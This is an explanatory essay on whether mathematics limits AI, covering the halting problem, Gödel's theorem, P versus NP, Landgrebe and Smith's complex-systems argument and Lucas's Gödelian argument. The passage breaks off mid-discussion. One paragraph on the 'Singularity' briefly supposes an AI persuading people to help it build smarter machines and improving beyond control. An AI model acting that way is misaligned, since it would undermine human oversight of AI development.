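# Are there theoretical limits to what AI can do?

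## What it means to say a machine cannot do something

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with programs that do tasks people need intelligence for, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. People have long asked whether mathematics or logic makes some of these tasks permanently impossible for machines. The theorems they still use to answer this question date from the 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer.

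The most sweeping recent argument that AI has theoretical limits comes from *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals human intelligence or copes with the human world about as well as people do, is mathematically impossible because the brain is a complex system and nobody can model such systems well enough. In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. Others argue for limits based on the difficulty of learning from examples, or on theorems about language models, the programs that generate text in today's chatbots. Opponents reply that the brain is itself a physical system, which a computer could in principle imitate, and that the famous theorems rule out only perfect solvers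 of very general problems. Much of this disagreement depends on what "cannot" means and which machines it covers.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a person or device can follow mechanically. Logicians had the idea long before computers and called it an "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method. It has a finite number of exact instructions, it produces the result after finitely many steps if followed without error, a human being could carry it out with only pencil and paper, and it requires no insight or ingenuity. Long division meets all four conditions. So does the truth table, a method for finding out whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true. You list every combination of true and false for the formula's variables and work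 out the formula's value for each.

In 1936 Alan Turing replaced this informal idea with an exact one. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table of rules determines everything the machine does. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, the table lists the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state. For example, a machine with two states and a blank tape can print 010101 without end by writing 0 in one state and 1 in the other, moving right and switching states after each symbol. Adding two numbers takes only a few more rules.

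A Turing machine has unlimited tape and unlimited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that these assumptions ensure no problem counts as uncomputable merely because memory or time ran out. Some problems that a Turing machine can solve would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. If a Turing machine cannot solve a problem, a faster chip or a larger data centre will not help. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the rule table of any other Turing machine from its own tape and carries it out. Ordinary computers are finite versions of this machine. The same limits apply to a trained neural network, since running one amounts to a very long series of additions and multiplications on stored numbers.

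The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever an effective method can. It is not a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal notion, though a few logicians think a proof is possible. The usual evidence for it is that several people independently defined computability in ways that looked quite different, and all arrived at the same class of functions. The thesis is about people as much as machines, because in 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who calculated by rote, and Turing meant to analyse the clerk's work.

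### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. It is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. Martin Davis formulated this version in the early 1950s, though textbooks commonly credit it to Turing, who proved closely related results in 1936. The proof is short, and *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) presents it in a form that needs no mathematics.

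1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect predictor. Given the text of any program and an input, it always finishes, and it always outputs the right verdict, "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use it to build a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs the predictor to find out what that program would do if its input were its own text.
3. Contrary then does the opposite. If the verdict is "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
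4. Now run Contrary on its own text. If the predictor's verdict on this run is "stops", Contrary loops forever, and the verdict was wrong. If the verdict is "runs forever", Contrary stops, and the verdict was wrong again.

So no perfect predictor exists. The argument applies however the predictor works, even if it learned from a trillion examples. But for any given predictor, the argument produces one program on which that predictor fails, and it does not show how many others there are.

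A problem can be proved undecidable by translating a known undecidable problem into it. Zhang's example is Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of telling whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In work published in 1971, Yuri Matiyasevich showed how to turn a program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. A method for all such equations would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes this theorem as a generalisation of the halting result.

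Logicians use the word "undecidable" in two ways. They call a single statement undecidable when a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove it, as in Gödel's theorem below. Here the word describes a problem for which no algorithm answers every case correctly. Only a problem with infinitely many inputs can be undecidable in this sense. A single yes-or-no question in mathematics can't be, even if it is unsettled, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

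Proving that no Turing machine can do something does not prove that no machine can. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the thesis describes an imaginary machine that performs each step in half the time of the step before. It completes infinitely many steps in twice the time the first step takes, so it could determine whether a program stops by running it. A Turing machine therefore cannot match every conceivable machine. Whether it can match every machine that the laws of physics allow is still debated. The distinction makes no difference for present-day AI because it runs on ordinary digital hardware.

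### Gödel's first theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs can be checked mechanically. Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. In the stronger form, the theorem is that every formal system that meets three conditions has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The system must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. A mechanical procedure must be able to list its axioms. The system must also contain enough arithmetic to express and verify basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

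The proof uses arithmetic to express statements about proofs. It assigns a code number to every formula and every proof in the system. Checking whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is then a calculation, and the system can express calculations. With some ingenuity, one can write an arithmetical statement G, called the Gödel sentence of the system, that is true exactly when no number codes a proof of G. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas's paraphrase of G, "This formula is unprovable-in-the-system".

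Suppose the system proved G. Some number would then code that proof. The system has enough arithmetic to confirm this, so it would also prove that such a number exists. That is the denial of G, so the system would be inconsistent. Hence, if the system is consistent, it has no proof of G. G is true exactly when the system has no proof of it, so a consistent system cannot prove G even though G is true.

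That argument shows that G is true if the system is consistent, so anyone who claims to know that G is true must first know that the system is consistent. The theorem also concerns provability in a particular system. Adding G as an axiom makes it provable, but the enlarged system then has an unprovable Gödel sentence of its own. The theorem does not produce a truth that no system could prove.

### Problems that are solvable but too expensive

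Many problems have an algorithm that nobody could ever finish running. A truth table, for example, has 2ⁿ rows for a formula with *n* variables, so every new variable doubles the work. A computer that checks a billion rows a second would take about a second for 30 variables, some 37 years for 60, and about 40 trillion years for 100, which is thousands of times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time. By comparison, an algorithm that needs *n*³ steps would take the original computer a thousandth of a second for 100 variables.

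Computer scientists accordingly draw a rough line between polynomial running times, which grow like some fixed power of the input's size, and those that grow faster. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a solution that an algorithm can *check* in polynomial time, however hard it may be to find. The journalists Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the example of a sudoku, which is slow to fill in but quick to verify. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed list, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly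 faster than trying all the groups of 300, and there are far too many to try.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the group of friends is NP-hard, and so is finding values that make a truth-table formula true. According to Fortnow, there are tens of thousands of such problems, and either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. This is the question of whether P equals NP, and it remains open in December 2026. Most computer scientists expect that the two differ, but they disagree about how near a proof is. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", whereas Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in late November that he now feels one is not far off. That same week Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to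 Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the Anthropic proof shows that computing one particular formula, the permanent of a table of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial. There is no such proof yet for ordinary NP-hard problems, so the claim that they have no fast algorithm still depends on the assumption that P does not equal NP.

NP-hardness is also a worst-case result, a theorem about the hardest inputs of a problem that may not hold for typical ones. For example, if no user of the network has as many as 299 friends, the answer to Fortnow's puzzle is no, and a program can find that out by counting. Fortnow remarks that P ≠ NP could be true even if programs "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Conversely, P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use. In this report, "intractable" means solvable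 in principle, but requiring computing resources that grow too fast for large inputs in the worst case.

### Senses of "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith are more careful than most about the word on which their thesis depends. Their book separates three senses of it.

Something is *technically* impossible if present technology cannot do it. One example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it consumes. What is technically impossible now may become possible later. In December 2022, a laser experiment in California released more energy from a fuel capsule than the laser light had delivered, though still much less than the lasers drew from the grid.

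Something is *physically* impossible if it would break a law of physics. Here they cite the scallop theorem but state it too broadly, claiming that no swimmer of any type can make headway in a very viscous fluid. The theorem covers only swimmers whose stroke looks the same run backwards, like a scallop opening and closing its shell. It doesn't rule out bacteria, which swim by rotating a corkscrew-shaped tail. The error is small, but it is typical of how limits become overstated when people repeat them without their conditions.

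Something is *mathematically* impossible if mathematics alone rules out a solution, whatever the data or hardware. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, mostly use "impossible" in this sense, and they insist that their claim about AGI does not concern computing speed or hardware. Their examples are the halting problem and an analytical solution of the n-body problem, that is, a general formula for the paths of several bodies attracting one another by gravity. Astronomers can still calculate where the planets will be without such a formula, by working forward numerically in small steps.

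The truth table with 100 variables fits none of these three senses. A method for completing it exists, no law of nature forbids carrying it out, and a cleverer device is unlikely to help. The task is impossible in a fourth sense, *within given resources*, because it would take more time, memory or energy than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) draws the same contrast between a laptop, which would need decades to do what a supercomputer does in minutes, and a pocket calculator, which cannot do some of what the laptop does even in principle.

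The claim that AI cannot predict the weather can mean different things. As a technical claim, it means that no existing system can, say, reliably forecast rainfall for one town three weeks ahead, and a better system next year would refute it. As a physical claim, it must rest on a physical law, perhaps that the outcome depends on differences in the air too small for any instrument to measure. As a claim about resources, it might mean that the right calculation is known but takes a week to produce tomorrow's forecast.

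The mathematical reading requires an argument that no model of the required quality can be obtained. Landgrebe and Smith are committed to something like it, since their 2026 paper counts all of inanimate nature among the complex systems. But they also allow that mathematics can model such systems partially, approximately and for limited purposes, so a good weather forecast for tomorrow would not be evidence against their view. "Predict" is as ambiguous here as "cannot". A farmer deciding whether to cut hay needs a forecast much less detailed than the exact state of the atmosphere, and a proof that the exact state cannot be predicted would not necessarily rule out that forecast.

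### Which machines a limit covers

The halting problem and Rice's theorem limit every computer, no matter how its programs were produced. They also limit people to the extent that people follow rules mechanically. Gödel's theorem limits any machine whose proved statements all come from a single consistent formal system of the kind described above. Lucas raised the question of whether people can do more than follow rules.

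Other limits apply to systems that learn from data, because a finite number of examples fits many different rules. Brcic and Yampolskiy, who sort impossibility theorems partly by whether they apply to symbolic or learning systems, place the "no free lunch" theorems in the learning group. If every possible learning problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average, so none is better than guessing. The theorems are correct, but their premise is strange. If every pattern is as likely as every other, past data can't help predict anything. When problems have some structure in common, one algorithm can beat another.

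The narrowest limits apply to a single architecture, or way of building a network. Brcic and Yampolskiy list among them the "no-flattening" theorems, which concern functions that a network with many layers computes efficiently and a network with few layers can match only much less efficiently. Engineers can get around such a limit by adding layers, or by connecting the network to an ordinary program that does the missing step. A theorem about the network alone then no longer covers the whole system. For example, a proof that some kind of language model cannot reliably do long multiplication would not show that an AI system containing that model and a calculator cannot.

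Landgrebe and Smith make the broadest claim, that no AI software can reach human-level general intelligence, whether it uses deep neural networks or any other method anyone might invent.

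## Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith can make such a broad claim because their argument is mostly about how much of the brain mathematics can describe, and very little about how computers work.

Landgrebe and Smith have both worked in computing. Landgrebe has a background in mathematics, neuroscience and bioinformatics, and he founded Cognotekt, a German company that has supplied AI systems for insurance claims, property management and medical billing since 2013. Smith teaches philosophy at the University at Buffalo and works on ontology, which in computing means defining categories precisely enough for different databases to share them. His work led to an international standard. In the book they call themselves "fervent optimists" about the kinds of AI they consider achievable.

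### From conversation to complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith first argued, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), that nobody can model human dialogue mathematically, so nobody can program a computer to master it. Since a machine with general intelligence would have to master dialogue, they concluded that there can be no such machine. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), they no longer needed the premise about language, and argued that engineers cannot build a machine with even the intelligence of an insect.

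Landgrebe and Smith's book, published in August 2022, derives both conclusions from a general account of complex systems. The second edition, published in 2025, is longer but keeps the same core argument. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith restated the formal part of the argument in terms of ergodicity, a property of processes explained below. They also answered two objections: that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including brains, and that rising test scores show general intelligence is approaching.

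Landgrebe and Smith's claim became stronger over these years. In 2019 they wrote that human dialogue was beyond what is possible "given our current mathematics". In 2021 they still allowed that suitable methods might appear, but only if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally. By the time of the book, they were writing that "not possible" meant "not ever". Their reason, given in the 2026 paper, is that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required, even with the help of the optimisation algorithms that train neural networks.

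### The premises

Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument of the book in seven labelled steps, which in slightly plainer words are these:

- A1. Building an AGI takes technology at least comparable to people in intelligence. This follows from the definition of AGI.
- A2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system, in software.
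- B1. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that lets them predict what the system does.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. So nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- C. So AGI is impossible.

The reasoning is valid, provided "such a model" in B2 means a model of the quality that B1 requires. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject A2, B1, B2 or B3.

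Critics dispute A2, the premise that excludes short cuts, arguing that a machine might match people without working as they do. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested one short cut, which is to let intelligence evolve inside a computer. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive that every organism has, or how to reproduce evolutionary pressure outside artificial settings such as a Petri dish. They also argue that evolution would be harder to emulate than any of the intelligent animals it produced, because it is more complex.

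For B1, Landgrebe and Smith use the example of a parrot looking for food. Plain English is enough to describe what the parrot does, but predicting what it will do next takes a causal model, which has to be mathematical. They say this model must be "synoptic and adequate". It must cover the system's behaviour as a whole, not just one reflex, and be accurate enough for the engineering job.

The argument depends mostly on B2. Landgrebe and Smith support it by surveying the available kinds of mathematical model and giving a reason why each one fails. They gave an early version of the survey in 2019. Differential equations, which relate a quantity's rate of change to its present value, work well for heat spreading from a source, but only with a few variables whose relations stay fixed. Models of random processes can handle some disorder as long as the disorder is itself regular. A standard model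 of share prices, for instance, assumes that each price change is independent of earlier ones and that the pattern of changes stays the same over time. Real markets break both assumptions, and the models fail when many investors change their minds together. Neural networks need many examples that represent future cases, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that complex systems never supply them.

Landgrebe and Smith also cite evidence from neuroscience and physics. The standard neuroscience textbook has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics. In 1941 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published two papers that raised hopes of a mathematical understanding of turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids. Landgrebe and Smith say physicists later gave up those hopes.

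Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. One could always say that physics might change to allow such a machine, just as one could say that mathematics might change to allow a model of the mind. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), they say that such a change in mathematics would take a greater revolution than Newton and Leibniz's invention of the calculus, and that they do not expect it.

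B2 has weaker support than the comparison suggests. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, which have survived every test for well over a century. No comparably established law rules out a good model of a brain. Nor is B2 a theorem like the undecidability of the halting problem, whose proof covers every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. A survey of known methods can't cover undiscovered ones, but it can show that the known methods fail for a common reason. Landgrebe and Smith think the reason is that mathematics captures regularities, and complex systems keep departing from them.

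Landgrebe and Smith infer from the impossibility of AGI that there can be no "Singularity", a supposed point after which the development of AI becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. To start it, they say, an AI would have to engineer a machine more intelligent than itself. At first it would need human help, so it would have to persuade people to cooperate on a long series of complicated goals. Their claim that only an AGI could do this is separate from their claim that AGI is impossible. If a program with large gaps in its abilities could still design better programs, runaway improvement might happen even if AGI is impossible.

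### Logic systems and complex systems

The meaning of B2 and B3 depends on the term "complex system", which Landgrebe and Smith define by contrast with "logic system". A logic system is one whose behaviour people can predict with explicit equations or rules. *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence* gives the solar system, a toaster and a car radio as examples. By this definition, every machine that does what its engineers intended is a logic system, however complicated it is. So is a trained neural network, and Landgrebe and Smith include even the language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion adjustable numbers.

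Physicists describe a system by its phase space, the set of all the states it could be in, with one dimension for each variable. A pendulum's phase space has two dimensions, because its angle and speed together determine its state. The list of variables stays the same in a logic system, but Landgrebe and Smith say that it changes in a complex system. They name seven properties of complex systems.

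1. They change and evolve. New kinds of element appear, and so do new ways for elements to interact. A language does this whenever somebody coins a word.
2. How the elements interact depends on the elements themselves, so behaviour is irregular and nobody can repeat it exactly. Stock markets and the weather are examples. No experimenter can run last Tuesday's trading again.
3. Several forces act at once and may affect one another, which the authors call "force overlay". Their example is a party guest who wants the chocolate éclair the host is offering and also wants to lose weight.
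4. They are non-ergodic. Roughly, watching such a system for a long time does not reveal a stable pattern of how often it is in each state. Landgrebe and Smith point to children in a school playground, where patterns of play form but can break up at any moment for any of an open-ended number of reasons.
5. They are driven, meaning that a supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium. Plants draw on sunlight, and animals on plants or other animals. Machines are driven too, but the authors set this aside because it has no bearing on a machine's main function. A computer constantly gives off heat, for example, and this makes no difference to how people use it.
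6. They depend on context. The Moon responds to gravity in the same way everywhere, whereas a housefly that gets caught behind a window pane begins to behave erratically.
7. They are chaotic. Simon's *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023) gives the usual definition, that small differences at the start may lead to large differences later. For the brain, Landgrebe and Smith add that the measurements needed for a prediction are orders of magnitude finer than any instrument can make.

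The brain plausibly has all seven properties, so B3 is hard to dispute. It is less clear that each property is an obstacle to modelling. A double pendulum, made of two rods hinged end to end, is chaotic, yet each of its equations fits on one line and a computer can reproduce the way it moves. But nobody can forecast the position of a particular double pendulum far ahead. The solar system is also chaotic over many millions of years, and Landgrebe and Smith count it as a logic system. The first property is a more serious obstacle, because a model has a fixed list of variables and cannot describe any new ones the system acquires.

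Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with two machines. A missile defence system tracks objects that obey Newton's laws, and the variables never change. A self-driving car in San Francisco, or in the mountains around Lake Tahoe, may meet a flock of birds flying low over the road just as a child runs out after a ball. An engineer has to account for everything that might cross the car's path, and they argue that nobody can list it all beforehand.

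### How the argument differs from Dreyfus's

People who hear this argument often tell Landgrebe and Smith that they are repeating an old mistake. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when most AI programs worked by applying logical rules to symbols. He argued that such programs were bound to fail because human thinking does not follow a logical pattern. People can explicitly state only the end product of a tiny part of what goes on in their minds. Dreyfus drew on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from lived experience, and especially on Martin Heidegger.

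Landgrebe and Smith think Dreyfus was right, but they want different grounds for his conclusion, because an AI researcher could accept everything he wrote about rules and switch to neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. An argument from the mathematics of complex systems, if it works, covers both rule-based programs and neural networks. Landgrebe and Smith also insist that they appeal to nothing beyond physics. In their 2026 paper they describe their position as a strict materialism, on which the brain obeys the laws of nature and the only problem is that nobody can turn those laws into a usable model of it.

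Landgrebe and Smith still draw on phenomenology for their definition of intelligence, which they take from Max Scheler, a German philosopher of the 1920s. By his definition, an organism acts intelligently when it responds suddenly and appropriately to a situation that is new to it, without training or trial and error. A program that beats every human at the board game Go after millions of practice games is not intelligent by this standard, and more practice could not make it so. Some of their disagreement with AI researchers therefore comes from this definition rather than from their mathematical argument. The second half of the book's definition of AGI, about coping with the human world as well as people do, is easier to test because it concerns results.

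### Ergodicity and Peters's gamble

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith make ergodicity central to their argument. They use the standard mathematical definition, which requires some background to understand.

Ergodicity is defined for a process with a set of possible states, a probability for each region of that set, and a rule *T* that moves the system from its state at one moment to its state at the next. *T* must preserve the probabilities, so a region with a one-in-ten chance of containing the system now has the same chance at every later step. A region is invariant if a system inside it never leaves and a system outside it never enters. The process is ergodic if every invariant region has probability 0 or 1, which means the states do not split into two separate parts that each have a real chance of containing the system.

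In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved what follows from this. Let *g* be some quantity that depends on the state, such as the speed of a molecule. For an ergodic process and almost every starting state *x*,

(1/*n*) · [*g*(*x*) + *g*(*Tx*) + *g*(*T*²*x*) + … + *g*(*T*ⁿ⁻¹*x*)] → E[*g*] as *n* grows.

The left side is the average over time along a single path. The right side, E[*g*], is the average over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who watches one path of an ergodic process for long enough will therefore learn the average over all its possible states.

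These definitions agree with the textbooks, but the paper's everyday illustration does not fit them. Landgrebe and Smith say the particles in a bottle of water at rest are ergodic, meaning that each will at some time return to exactly the position it once had. That is closer to a different property, recurrence. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a system of this kind almost always returns as near as you like to where it started, whether or not it is ergodic. Suppose there are two sealed bottles, and a molecule is equally likely to be in either. A molecule in the left bottle will keep returning close to its old positions, but it will never visit the right bottle. "Being in the left bottle" is then an invariant region with probability one half, so the process is not ergodic. An older illustration of theirs, gas in a sealed container, is better. A molecule of the gas spends time in each region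 in proportion to the region's volume, so over a long period it is in any given quarter of the container for a quarter of the time.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is ½ · 1.5 + ½ · 0.6 = 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5% a round.

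Suppose a great many people each start with $100. After one round, half of them have $150 and half have $60, and the mean is $105. After two rounds, a quarter have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The mean has risen to $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. A win and a loss, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 · 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long run a player wins about half the rounds, so wealth shrinks by about 10% every two rounds, or about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

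| Rounds played | Mean wealth of all players | Wealth of the middle player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 4 | $121.55 | $81.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 20 | $265.33 | $34.87 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, fewer than one player in seven is ahead, and the mean is high only because a few players have enormous fortunes. Anyone who keeps playing will almost certainly end up with next to nothing. The average over players therefore does not predict what happens to one player over time, so wealth in this game is non-ergodic.

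### Why a changed world removes the guarantee

Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning through the difference between two kinds of error. Take a spam filter, which reads an email *x* and guesses whether a person would call it spam. Write *y* for the person's verdict, *f* for the filter, and ℓ for the penalty, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The empirical risk is the average penalty on *n* emails that somebody has collected:

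R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) · [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

The true risk is the average penalty the filter would incur over everything it might meet, where *D* is the distribution that emails and verdicts come from:

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*

Engineers can calculate the empirical risk, but they care about the true risk, which they can't observe. Training adjusts the filter to make the empirical risk small. A filter can do well on its training emails by memorising them, so engineers check it on emails they held back.

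If 10,000 held-back emails are drawn independently from the same distribution as future mail, there is less than a one in a thousand chance that the filter's error rates on the held-back emails and on future mail differ by more than two percentage points. So if the filter gets 2% of the held-back emails wrong, its owner can be confident that it will get no more than about 4% of future emails wrong.

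Now suppose that spammers invent a new trick, that 30% of next year's mail uses it, and that the filter misclassifies 60% of those messages. The overall error is 0.7 · 2% + 0.3 · 60%, or about 19%. Nobody could have predicted this from the 10,000 emails, because none of them used the trick. The guarantee holds only if the distribution of the training data, *D*₀, is the same as the distribution of the data met in use, *D*₁. Landgrebe and Smith maintain that for human intelligence and its surroundings, *D*₁ will always contain something that *D*₀ lacks.

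The mathematics of risk is standard and correct, but the link to ergodicity is weaker than the paper suggests. Wealth in Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet the game is not hard to learn. The odds never change, so a program that watched a few hundred rounds could estimate them and predict both the rising mean and the ruin of the typical player. Conversely, a program that has seen only July temperatures will do badly in January, although the seasons repeat regularly. Non-ergodic behaviour and a shift between training and use can therefore each occur without the other. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the gamble does not carry over to real complex systems.

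The argument works better if it rests on the first of the seven properties, that new kinds of element and situation keep arising. Training data from the past will then always miss some of what comes later. Such a system does not fit the definition of ergodicity, which assumes a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities. The argument then depends on how much novelty the world produces and how far what a machine has learned carries over to it. Losing a guarantee also does not prove that a machine will fail, since the filter might still catch the new trick if it resembles an old one.

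### More conversations than anyone could record

Conversation is Landgrebe and Smith's main example of endless novelty. They treat it as a test that any AGI would have to pass, because nearly all useful work involves other people's words. Even a robot that only carried goods would need to follow instructions and heed warnings. Their 2019 standard requires the machine to talk aloud for any length of time, take the initiative as people do, and see the other speaker's gestures and expressions. The human partner should never have to make the special effort that people make for machines.

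They list three obstacles. No known type of mathematical model fits dialogue. Dialogue varies so much that nobody could collect enough of it for training. And much of what people mean goes unsaid, so a recording leaves out the interpretations that connect one remark to the next.

For the first obstacle they rely on the Markov property. A process has this property if the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and not on how the process got there. Their example of a process without it is a conversation in which Mary says something in the seventh round that makes sense only in light of the third. Her remark reminds Jack of an experience she has never heard of, and he answers with it in mind. Mary finds the answer baffling, although it follows from what Jack was thinking.

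The second obstacle is partly the number of possible conversations. Suppose there are only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. There are then a million possible exchanges of two turns, a trillion of four, and 10³⁰ of ten. A collection of a trillion recorded conversations would contain at most one in a billion billion of the ten-turn exchanges. Real speakers have far more than 1,000 choices. In a long appendix, Landgrebe and Smith trace this variety to sources that include tone, dialect, pauses, lies, interruptions, social rank, and the possibility that someone else may arrive at any moment.

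But a large number of possibilities does not by itself prevent learning. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, and programs play it better than any human after seeing a tiny fraction of them. A pollster can likewise learn a good deal about 100 million voters from a sample of 1,000, because the sample comes from the same population. Landgrebe and Smith reply, in the more important half of their argument, that conversations do not form a fixed population. People change what they talk about and how, so there is no stable distribution to sample from, and even a bigger sample would only cover past conversations. Landgrebe and Smith point out that Go, unlike conversation, has fixed rules and games that a computer can score automatically.

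In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith predicted from this that a program trained on recorded conversations will fail, if not in the next conversation then in one soon after, and in a way that no human speaker does. They have since fitted chatbots, which are now widely used, into their theory as partial models. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they explain that a language model calculates which symbol is most likely to come next, given the text so far. The result can be very convincing when the request resembles the training text, but otherwise the model may invent journal articles or Swiss valleys. They say that a machine can emulate the mind only partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather.

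### What they allow AI to do

Landgrebe and Smith do not deny that a partial model can be very useful, and they call the successes of AI in translation and image recognition tremendous. They explain that a complex system produces some regular output, which a logic system can approximate. They apply this explanation to machine translation, and they give the sleep-wake cycle as an example of a pattern in human behaviour that people can model.

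Landgrebe and Smith recommend AI for narrow applications. In 2019 they described a system that checks repair bills for damaged car windows and answers customers who write in with a new address. They expected telephone and chat systems to soon handle a double-digit percentage of customer requests, since customers will speak clearly and use simple sentences to get a boring task done. By 2026 they were calling language models very effective in software engineering, as long as people carefully review the output. They class all of these systems as narrow AI. They include even large models that can switch between many tasks because, they argue, such models cannot cope with cases that are rare or absent in their training data.

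Landgrebe and Smith set a surprisingly low limit on what machines can do. They say that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow or a rabbit. The 2021 paper sets the limit even lower. It adopts a definition from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted machines that could move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. Ants and bees meet this definition, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine will, because an ant also lives among complex systems and is one itself.

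This follows from the premises, since B2 is about complex systems in general and every organism is one. Evidence against the argument therefore need not come from anything like a human mind. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, has 302 neurons. A computer model that predicted everything the worm does, accurately enough to stand in for it, would show that B2 is false.

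## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds surpass machines

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build a good enough model of the mind. J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that for any machine proposed as a model of the mind, there is a truth of arithmetic that a person can recognise but the machine cannot. That truth is the Gödel sentence of the machine's formal system, which the system cannot prove if it is consistent.

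### Lucas's argument

Lucas wrote his argument as continuous prose, but it breaks up into seven steps.

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has only a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions.
2. Anyone who knows these can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of the resulting formal system.
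3. People can do arithmetic, so a machine that models a mind must do arithmetic too. It must also be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement whatsoever, and people do not affirm everything.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the system has a Gödel sentence G that it cannot prove. The machine therefore cannot produce G as true.
5. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
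6. So a person can do something that this machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
7. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas's argument also covers machines that make random choices. He imagines one that chooses between alternatives by counting the radium atoms that have decayed in the last half-minute. To stay consistent, the machine may choose only among valid steps, all of which the formal system already contains.

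Lucas's conclusion does not rule out useful or even dangerous AI. He expected machines to outdo people in nearly every respect, and he admitted that the question they could not answer was "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". He thought engineers could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though no single machine could simulate all of it. He even allowed that a sufficiently complex machine might come to have a mind of its own, but he would then no longer call it a machine, because nobody could infer its limits from its parts.

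### Adding the missing sentence

An opponent can add the missing Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged system then has a Gödel sentence of its own. The recipe for finding these sentences is mechanical, so the opponent can program the machine to keep adding them without end, using what Lucas calls a "Gödelizing operator". A finite rule still generates all the axioms of the resulting system, Fω, so Gödel's theorem applies to it too, and the person again beats the machine with the Gödel sentence of Fω.

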